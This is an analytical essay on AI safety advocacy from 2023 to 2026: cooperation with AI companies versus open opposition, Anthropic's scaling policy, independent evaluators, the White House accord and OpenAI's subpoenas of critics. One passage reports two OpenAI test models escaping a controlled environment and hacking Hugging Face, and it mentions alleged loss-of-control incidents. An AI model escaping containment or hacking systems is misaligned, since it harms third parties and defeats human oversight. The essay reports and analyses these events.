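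The US executive order of October 2023 had more force because it required developers of the very largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary scheme survived the change of president. Officials renamed the American institute CAISI, and by that July its staff were testing ChatGPT Agent by trying to attack it. A voluntary arrangement that suits both sides can evidently outlast an order that a president can revoke alone. Laws are harder to undo than executive orders, but they can also be weakened. Transformer credits advocates inside regulatory bodies with helping to put testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act of 2024, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to dilute and delay the act.

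The US government later returned to pre-release testing under Trump, who was not fond of the AI safety community. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order as part of a turn towards caution after companies had been given a relatively free hand. Participation is voluntary, as Newsday notes. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by PPC Land, says Trump delayed signing that version after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish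 the framework.

This order would probably have come without years of work by safety advocates. It focused on cybersecurity, and the administration that issued it was soon attacking effective altruists by name. That fits Ngo's expectation that officials would recognise the danger themselves as it became less speculative. Earlier cooperation probably helped in a smaller way, because the government already had people who knew how to test models when it decided to have them tested.

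### Promises the companies made, and one they withdrew

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. A campaign that accused them of endangering humanity would have struggled to get their signatures. The signatures helped advocates because ministers and journalists found it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction once the people building the technology had acknowledged it.

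The statement committed its signers to nothing, and they gave up little by signing it. Alexander's essay quotes Altman's remark, made when he helped found OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. After saying that in public, signing a sentence about extinction was a small step for him. None of the three signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which asked for much more.

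A pledge is easier to check when it includes a number. OpenAI pledged at least a fifth of its computing resources to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* recounts that Jan Leike, formerly a leading safety researcher at the company, said in 2024 that it had not kept its word. Altman responded by repeating the pledge.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, was more ambitious. It required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Many who favoured cooperation saw such policies as a model for the industry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told McLean that Conjecture, another AI safety company, was wrong to oppose sensible proposals like these for not going far enough.

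Conjecture's suspicion now looks fairly reasonable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is Alexander's race argument, now used by a company to release itself from a promise. No law had required Anthropic to write the policy, so it was free to rewrite it.

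The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and Anthropic has let outsiders examine the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, the use of AI to develop further AI, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

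### The letter, the essay and the accord

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anybody to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

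The letter is probably the inside game's most impressive achievement, since outsiders could not have recruited those signatories. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* called it the most important open letter in years, partly because it showed how much support such a request could attract. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so its endorsement may mean little more than that the company had no objection to the final text. The signatories also conceded that no company could realistically hold back alone, so the letter relied on the government to act, though the government had not promised to do anything.

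That summer's news may explain the letter better than years of friendly persuasion do. 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped from a controlled environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The organisers presumably needed more than a week to agree a text and collect over a thousand names, so the hack is unlikely to have started the project, but it may well have attracted more signatures and made the companies keener to endorse the letter.

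Amodei, at least, had asked for tougher rules before the hack. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he complains that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder, he wanted to require qualified outsiders to test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could make those dangers worse. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. His proposal was also partly a response to events, since his evidence included the disruption that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had caused in cybersecurity.

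On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators, the one proposal it could carry out alone. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment. The Indian Express describes the essay as a response to the summer's hacking incidents. It reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected it.

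Trump preferred a milder approach. On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method.

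The incidents explain the accord more easily than they explain the letter. The accord asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways, which is what had happened in July. Advocates had long promoted outside evaluation, and they may deserve credit for its inclusion. But the point of both the letter and the essay was to limit how fast companies go, and nothing in the accord does that.

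### What the companies have done since

Anthropic acted fairly quickly, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show.

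| Evaluator | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
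| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

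OpenAI had other reasons to want credible reviewers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company the same week, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the lawsuit can't have started the talks, because Reuters had already reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

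Earlier cooperation also mattered here, apart from the incidents. METR's list of partnerships includes a review of an Anthropic risk report from October 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. When companies needed outsiders whom the public might believe, METR already had trained staff, tested methods and some of the companies' trust. Without that earlier work, fear of another hack might still have led the companies to hire auditors, but those auditors may not have known what to look for.

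This kind of access led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR had warned in its May review that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

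Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His reason is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. He adds in his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the investigation began well before the September pledge and was separate from it. Anthropic therefore can't count the investigation as the pledge's first result.

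Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood. The evaluators can tell the public that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but they can't make the company act.

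The accord's signatories agreed on more precise dates at the White House on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that same January date. A company that misses a deadline would face some embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

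### Safetywashing and regulatory capture

In the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive called on the AI industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up. People who suspect AI companies of safetywashing can cite this as a strong example.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In this case, frightened legislators would pass rules that a rich company could afford to follow but a start-up couldn't. Critics who allege safetywashing instead think the companies' talk of danger won't restrain the companies themselves. Both accusations could be true of a cynical company that used such talk to hold back its competitors without restraining itself.

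Close ties between advocates and companies make both charges more believable. A researcher who depends on a company for a job or for access to its models has a reason to avoid criticizing it. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the community was too cosy with the companies, and McLean notes that some contracts impose lifelong limits on what people can say about a former employer. In a 2024 letter quoted by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns publicly. Altman said OpenAI had by then removed clauses requiring departing employees to keep quiet.

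The same ties can make a safety campaign look like a company's lobbying operation, and Alexander had given Sacks evidence for this view. In 2022 he wrote that rules allowing only three big companies to research AGI, slowly and carefully, would satisfy safety advocates and delight the three companies. He called this regulatory capture and said he hated the idea as "a sort-of-libertarian" but would accept it if nothing else worked.

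Defenders of cooperation can answer the charge of safetywashing by pointing to evaluators who publish unfavourable findings. METR says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and received much deeper access in October, so the criticism doesn't seem to have ended the relationship. This is a good answer to the fear that evaluators will stay silent to keep their access, though it comes from only one evaluator, and the companies still choose who reviews them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that criticism changes nothing, because a company can tolerate a damning report that can't stop it from doing what it wants. Adam Gleave, one of McLean's interviewees, thought the field needed more people, for example in universities, who were independent of corporate interests and unafraid to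 criticise companies.

Anthropic responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying it has tried to spare small firms. According to Lawfare, Amodei points out that the state laws Anthropic supported in California and New York apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute whether this protects them from extra costs. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, observes that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them after Anthropic took the lead, so he didn't start making them to protect a lead. This doesn't entirely clear him, since a company that is behind may also welcome rules that slow the leader. Sacks also has interests of his own, as a venture capitalist who reportedly helped to resist the 90-day review.

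The kind of capture Sacks described hadn't happened at the federal level by December 2026, because the accord created no legal duty that a start-up could fail to meet. The companies' freedom to pick their own examiners seems a more immediate worry, and it should trouble both sets of critics. The compulsory testing Amodei proposed in June would make it much harder for a company to ignore an unwelcome result, but it would also impose costs that the largest companies could most easily afford.

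## The case for openly opposing the AI companies

METR's staff can now work inside Anthropic and report that the company is speeding up, but they can't make it slow down. People who favour open opposition think bargaining usually ends this way. They argue that if the attempt to build superintelligence is itself the danger, an advocate who negotiates over audits and disclosure has already given up the main point by accepting that the company may carry on. They would rather tell the public plainly that the work should stop, and make it harder for companies to continue.

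### Pressure from outside

Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that the AI safety community was playing only the inside game of quiet work within institutions, largely by historical accident. When most people still thought of AI risk as science fiction, no other approach had much chance of success. ChatGPT made the subject respectable, but the community kept its old habits. Elmore wanted public advocacy to complement the inside game and didn't object to others continuing it.

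Elmore had come from animal advocacy, where she had seen some campaigners cooperate with a company while others opposed it. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, celebrated when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a clean-meat start-up, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Elmore argues that companies make voluntary promises when refusing would be worse for them. She thought AI companies had little reason to do what safety advocates wanted, beyond the goodwill of people like Sam Altman.

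Elmore predicted that evaluators would benefit too. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, depended on companies for access to their models. She wrote that with enough public pressure, the companies might be begging ARC to examine their work. Something like this happened in the autumn of 2026, although the pressure came mainly from that summer's hacking incidents.

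Elmore demanded a global, indefinite moratorium on more advanced models until developers could show that it was safe to proceed. She liked "pause AI" as a slogan because it is short and hard to misread, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A pause would also require the companies to prove their products safe, instead of leaving critics to prove them dangerous. She argued that demands for a halt would make people who ask for licensing or compulsory testing seem moderate, and so easier for legislators to agree with.

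Elmore and Ngo draw nearly opposite lessons from environmentalism. Ngo blames environmentalists for blocking nuclear power. Elmore points to the American law that requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of large projects. These assessments take 3.4 years on average, and she says a few extra years like that would be "a godsend" for AI. Most regulators see delay as a drawback, but she sees it as much of the benefit. Her approach could still repeat the mistake Ngo describes, since a clumsy rule could delay safety research along with everything else.

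### The argument from candour

Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, and a colleague who signed as Gabe were much harsher in October 2023, when they accused many people in the community of lying. They say they kept hearing in private that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but isn't feasible, so advocates should ask for something that is. Advocates were also supposed to keep quiet about wanting a halt, because people who knew would take them less seriously. Leahy and Gabe reply that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if everything the advocates say aloud is true.

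They complain that this reticence made their own work harder. Whenever they called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and ARC described its own version of such a policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. But where the middle lies depends on what people think others believe. If many supporters of these policies privately wanted a halt, politicians were getting a false picture of expert opinion. Leahy and Gabe told colleagues who felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of views people can express without seeming extreme, that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

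Leahy and Gabe wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce that in a sane world all progress towards AGI would stop, and that otherwise there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that everyone would die. Safety staff and company leaders who agreed would repeat the message, and the community would then openly organise against anyone who kept racing. Leahy and Gabe admitted that the first people to speak would suffer for it. They also held that people should be honest about matters this serious even if they believed that honesty made catastrophe more likely, a rule that the community's many consequentialists would find hard to accept.

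The post has a score of minus five on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the most popular reply objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams believed the proposed announcement. If they didn't, the campaign would treat ordinary disagreement as secret dishonesty. McLean's 17 interviewees disagreed even about what they feared most, so much of the disagreement was probably real.

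The charge is more convincing when an official has asked a direct question. One reader recalled the US Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, an industry critic who was also testifying, pointed out that unemployment wasn't Altman's worst fear. Asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He signed the extinction statement later that month, so he wasn't hiding the belief from everyone, but he gave legislators a vaguer answer.

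Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026. This supports Leahy and Gabe's distrust of the policy, but it doesn't show that the people who had endorsed the policy were lying.

Some of Conjecture's critics had a different worry, the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can take a risky step alone, the group most optimistic about the step is likely to take it, even if all the others think it's a mistake. Conjecture was more pessimistic about AI than most of the community, and a group linked to it had already run advertisements against safety efforts it considered too timid. The critics thought a minority shouldn't risk relationships that everyone else relied on. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a company that builds a technology its rivals and many of its own employees consider dangerous.

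### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted it to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it.

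The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, valued the statement partly because some people would refuse to sign it. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides the community into two camps. People in Camp A think capitalism, China or a lack of regulation makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first and do so safely. People in Camp B think nobody should be racing to build it. Both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Tegmark says he offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none of them signed.

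One of Tegmark's readers said he was dissolving a "conflationary alliance", in which people rally to the same phrase but mean different things by it. Almost anyone in the field can agree to reduce the risk of extinction, including someone who thinks the best way is to build superintelligence before a more reckless competitor does. People in Camp B think this plan is one of the most likely causes of extinction.

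Tegmark also claims that the camps tend to support different policies. Camp A prefers voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved the results of clinical trials. He says such standards would still allow powerful AI tools for science and medicine. In his experience, most politicians don't know about this disagreement and just ask whether he is a "boomer" or a "doomer".

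That claim about policy is weaker than it was. Amodei's proposals of June 2026 come close to what Tegmark says Camp B wants. The two still disagree about what a company should do before such laws exist. Anthropic kept building, and faster than before. A politician who compared only their legislative proposals might miss the disagreement that matters most to Tegmark.

Raemon, who had questioned Ngo's talk of virtue, thought Tegmark had found a real distinction but disliked that he told readers in the title to pick a side. He feared that naming the groups would harden them. He also noticed that Tegmark, who had complained about people reducing everything to "for" or "against", had put two quite different views into Camp B. Some of its members never want anyone to build superintelligence, and others would allow it once it was safe.

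Others replied that this difference doesn't matter in practice yet, because both groups want the race to stop now and governments can later lift a ban whatever its first supporters intended. One commenter cited PauseAI and the more radical Stop AI, which disagree about what should follow a moratorium but, at least in PauseAI's view, are currently on the same team.

Readers disagreed more about the people between the camps. One proposed a third group, who don't know whether aligning superintelligence or stopping the race will be easier and want both efforts to have enough money. Another called this group "fake", because nearly everyone who claimed the position was really supporting the race. He admitted that he might be wrong, but compared Camp A to a snack cake that was 90 per cent poison. His opponent replied that nobody calls a group male because 90 per cent of its members are men.

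The supposedly missing people were in the same discussion. One commenter said he worked on alignment because he expected Camp B to fail, but also helped Camp B wherever it had a chance. Raemon's fear looks reasonable, because the discussion had quickly turned from describing two tendencies to arguing about who was sincere.

Tegmark's supporters know that this kind of campaign can be unpleasant. One said he disliked polarisation but disliked the prospect of his loved ones dying more. He thought people sometimes have to fight or shame others to prevent something terrible. He also thought the habits that help an internet forum find the truth may not be the ones most likely to keep its members alive.

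### What the signatories agreed to

An OpenAI employee who supported thoughtful regulation gave more practical reasons for not signing. He wrote that there was no agreed definition of superintelligence, or agreed way to separate work on it from work on AI in general. He also expected a prohibition to push companies or countries into developing AI secretly, which he thought would be terrible for safety.

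Tegmark had explained that the vagueness was deliberate. He thinks people first have to agree that they want to ban something, and that experts and legislators can then work out the definitions, as they did with laws against child pornography. Another defender argued that the statement might not need to become law. In 1975 biologists agreed to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA research without legislation, and space agencies follow voluntary guidelines to avoid contaminating other planets.

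These replies don't fit together well. Tegmark wants binding standards eventually, while his defender said that moral pressure might be enough. One person could sign hoping for a treaty, and another hoping that scientists would restrain themselves. The statement may therefore have replaced one conflationary alliance with another, although its members at least agree that the companies should stop.

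The demand for public support also put people off. One reader, who had signed the 2023 statement, said he would have signed this one too if it had asked only for proof of safety. He doubted that polls or votes were a good way to make a critical decision, and listed smallpox vaccination, seat belts and unleaded petrol as good things that many people had opposed. Others answered that humanity could have a say without holding a referendum on every invention. Advocates who appeal to the public to justify their opposition have to accept some version of the demand for public support, even though the public may one day want superintelligence.

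Some people who agreed with the statement may have stayed silent out of fear. According to Tegmark, someone at a leading company said he would sign if he weren't worried about the effect on his career. Tegmark offered to collect conditional promises, so that an employee could agree to sign only if, say, ten colleagues did. The OpenAI employee who opposed the statement still urged colleagues who supported it to sign, saying they would not suffer professionally. As far as he knew, none of those who had signed a petition for California's SB 1047 had.

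Another reader suspected that people were worried about how a future management might treat them, which current colleagues can't make promises about. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, did not sound so confident that month. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) quotes him beginning a fairly gentle public criticism of the company with "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". His worry doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished anyone for signing, but it makes it easier to understand why Tegmark's anonymous contact was afraid.

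### MIRI and the missing politics

MIRI made the most ambitious attempt to bring Camp B's argument to the general public. After two decades devoted mainly to research, it announced in 2024 that it would prioritize communication and policy, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or what they intended, so governments must stop its development by international agreement.

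Yudkowsky and Soares are open about what they want, but a reader of Tegmark's post who leaned towards Camp A complained that they don't explain how to get it. As he read it, their book calls for a mass movement and a treaty much broader than any existing one, but doesn't work out the details. He would have taken them more seriously if they had started from an agreement that rival countries had reached, such as the New START treaty on nuclear weapons or the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. He thought that, with Russia at war and China threatening Taiwan, a persuasive case for a ban wouldn't by itself produce one.

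He said the most serious political effort he had seen from the community was Sam Bankman-Fried's plan to gain influence in Congress through campaign donations. Someone who took part in the community's early political work thought this account was unfair. He said the work began before Bankman-Fried backed it, and that the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange was the main reason advocates did so little practical politics between 2022 and 2024. The collapse explains some of the delay, but advocates still lack a plan.

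A badly designed pause could also increase the danger. Opponents within the community describe governments restricting the training of new models while chip makers keep improving their products. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in a decade. When the pause ended, companies could suddenly train far more powerful systems, and safety researchers would have little time to study the models in between. Countries that hadn't joined the pause might meanwhile catch up, and a world authority strong enough to make every country join could become a tyranny.

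Elmore had considered part of this problem. She suggested also limiting chip production, or raising the permitted amount of computing power on a fixed schedule, and thought the time gained would be worth the risk. She also argued that campaigners should say what they want a law to achieve and leave its mechanisms to legislators. Most movements begin this way, but leaving the mechanisms to legislators is less reassuring when a flawed law might be worse than no law.

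Camp A's plan also has a large political gap. Racing safely requires the leading company to use its lead for safety, and its competitors to let it do so. By September 2026 Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that he no longer expected Anthropic to manage this alone.

### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas, which gave OpenAI's critics a new reason to be nervous, were part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competing AI company and was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business.

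One of them was Encode, a group with three employees that was working on California's SB 53. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, though it wasn't a party to the case. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces the demands, which included:

- records of any part that Musk, his companies, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg had played in Encode's work;
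- the names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
- all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI.

Even Mowshowitz, who is hostile to the subpoenas, saw nothing wrong with asking whether Musk had funded Encode. But OpenAI also demanded documents about SB 53 while legislators were still debating the bill, and that demand is much harder to connect with Musk's lawsuit.

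Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were funding its critics. He found it suspicious that a safety group had sided with Musk, and said "all documents" was standard language that lawyers on both sides would expect to narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said serving papers through a sheriff was also standard, and that OpenAI had only offered comments on SB 53, not opposed it. In the post Kwon was answering, Calvin had already said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called such suggestions "false and a distraction".

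Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped campaign against its restructuring, disputed Kwon's account of normal practice. He said nonprofits file briefs all the time, and parties very rarely respond with subpoenas. Encode's brief had already disclosed who funded the group's work on the case, and at least three of the other recipients had filed no brief, though they too opposed the restructuring. Page wasn't neutral, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also criticized the demands, telling Field that they were oppressive and would expose small groups to heavy legal fees.

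In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from requesting further evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). According to Field, the judge was reconsidering an earlier decision after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for.

Encode refused to hand over its private communications and found lawyers who worked for free. Tyler Johnston had a harder time. He was the only employee of The Midas Project, a watchdog that had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Insurers refused to cover the group, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute, and Johnston said that making a critic uninsurable is another way of limiting its speech. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* makes the episode sound more menacing than it was.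 By Field's account, the man at Johnston's door was a hired process server, and Johnston, who was away in California, received the papers by email.

The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI. Achiam made his remark about risking his career in a post about them, in which he warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who usually disagrees with safety advocates, said that the published demands didn't support Kwon's explanation. Kwon said that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when the period for gathering evidence closed.

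None of this shows that AI companies treat people who demand a halt to AI more harshly than people who compromise. Encode was promoting a fairly modest transparency law. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, even though its staff had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and said they had no connection with Musk. Polite critics evidently can't count on gentler treatment when they threaten something a company badly wants.

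Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, thought the subpoenas were drawing attention away from the restructuring, which OpenAI completed that October. Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, which was the question the nonprofits had been asking.

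## Did the community's own conduct create its opponents?

OpenAI had a restructuring to protect when it subpoenaed its critics, but many of the people who turned against the AI safety community in 2023 had no business interest of that kind. Ngo's theory is that these people saw a small group gathering power and resisted it, while the rival theory is that safety advocates obstructed other interests these people had.

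If the community's conduct created most of the opposition, some critics should have no money at stake, and they should object just as strongly when other groups behave the same way. If conflicting interests created most of it, opposition should come from people who stand to lose if the community succeeds, and better conduct shouldn't reduce it much. A third possibility is that critics heard the argument that AI could cause extinction and thought it was wrong.

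### The quarrel with AI ethics researchers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors objected within days. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

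The authors replied jointly through DAIR (2023), the research institute founded by one of them, Timnit Gebru. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought the letter's fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They complained that the letter ignored harms AI companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from the people who build AI systems to the systems.

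They also objected to the institute's values, which they associated with longtermism and a future of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space. They wanted decisions about AI to involve the people it already affects, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work companies had taken. Money was another complaint. Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and the critics thought most academics enjoying the AI boom were too dependent on Silicon Valley to decide for everyone else.

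*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects grievances from both sides. Some ethics researchers said safety people had dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" or arguments about status. Some had suffered professionally for raising those concerns, often at companies that now spend heavily on safety or at least talk about it.

Safety researchers complained that their critics preferred insults to arguments, calling their fears a fetish or a religion and language models "spicy autocorrect". They thought that fixing only present harms might be futile if a much larger disaster was coming. They also rejected the charge that their concerns were rooted in eugenics, arguing that a case for machines being dangerous can be sound whatever else its proponents believe. When a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023)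 asked why people shouldn't worry about both present and future risks, and about how they are connected.

The community's own conduct explains the ethics researchers' opposition fairly well, since most of their complaints would not have earned them any money. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, but she wasn't defending its business. The ethics researchers did compete with safety researchers for grants and attention, so they had some self-interest.

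Disagreement about the risk itself probably matters more than the community's conduct. Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel arises partly because ethics researchers and the safety community give very different odds of AI escaping human control. Someone who thinks this is close to impossible will consider money spent on preventing it wasted, however the recipients behave. Ethics researchers who later decided that the danger was real would provide better evidence. If they still distrusted the safety community, its conduct would be the more likely cause.

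### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The complaint about distraction is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

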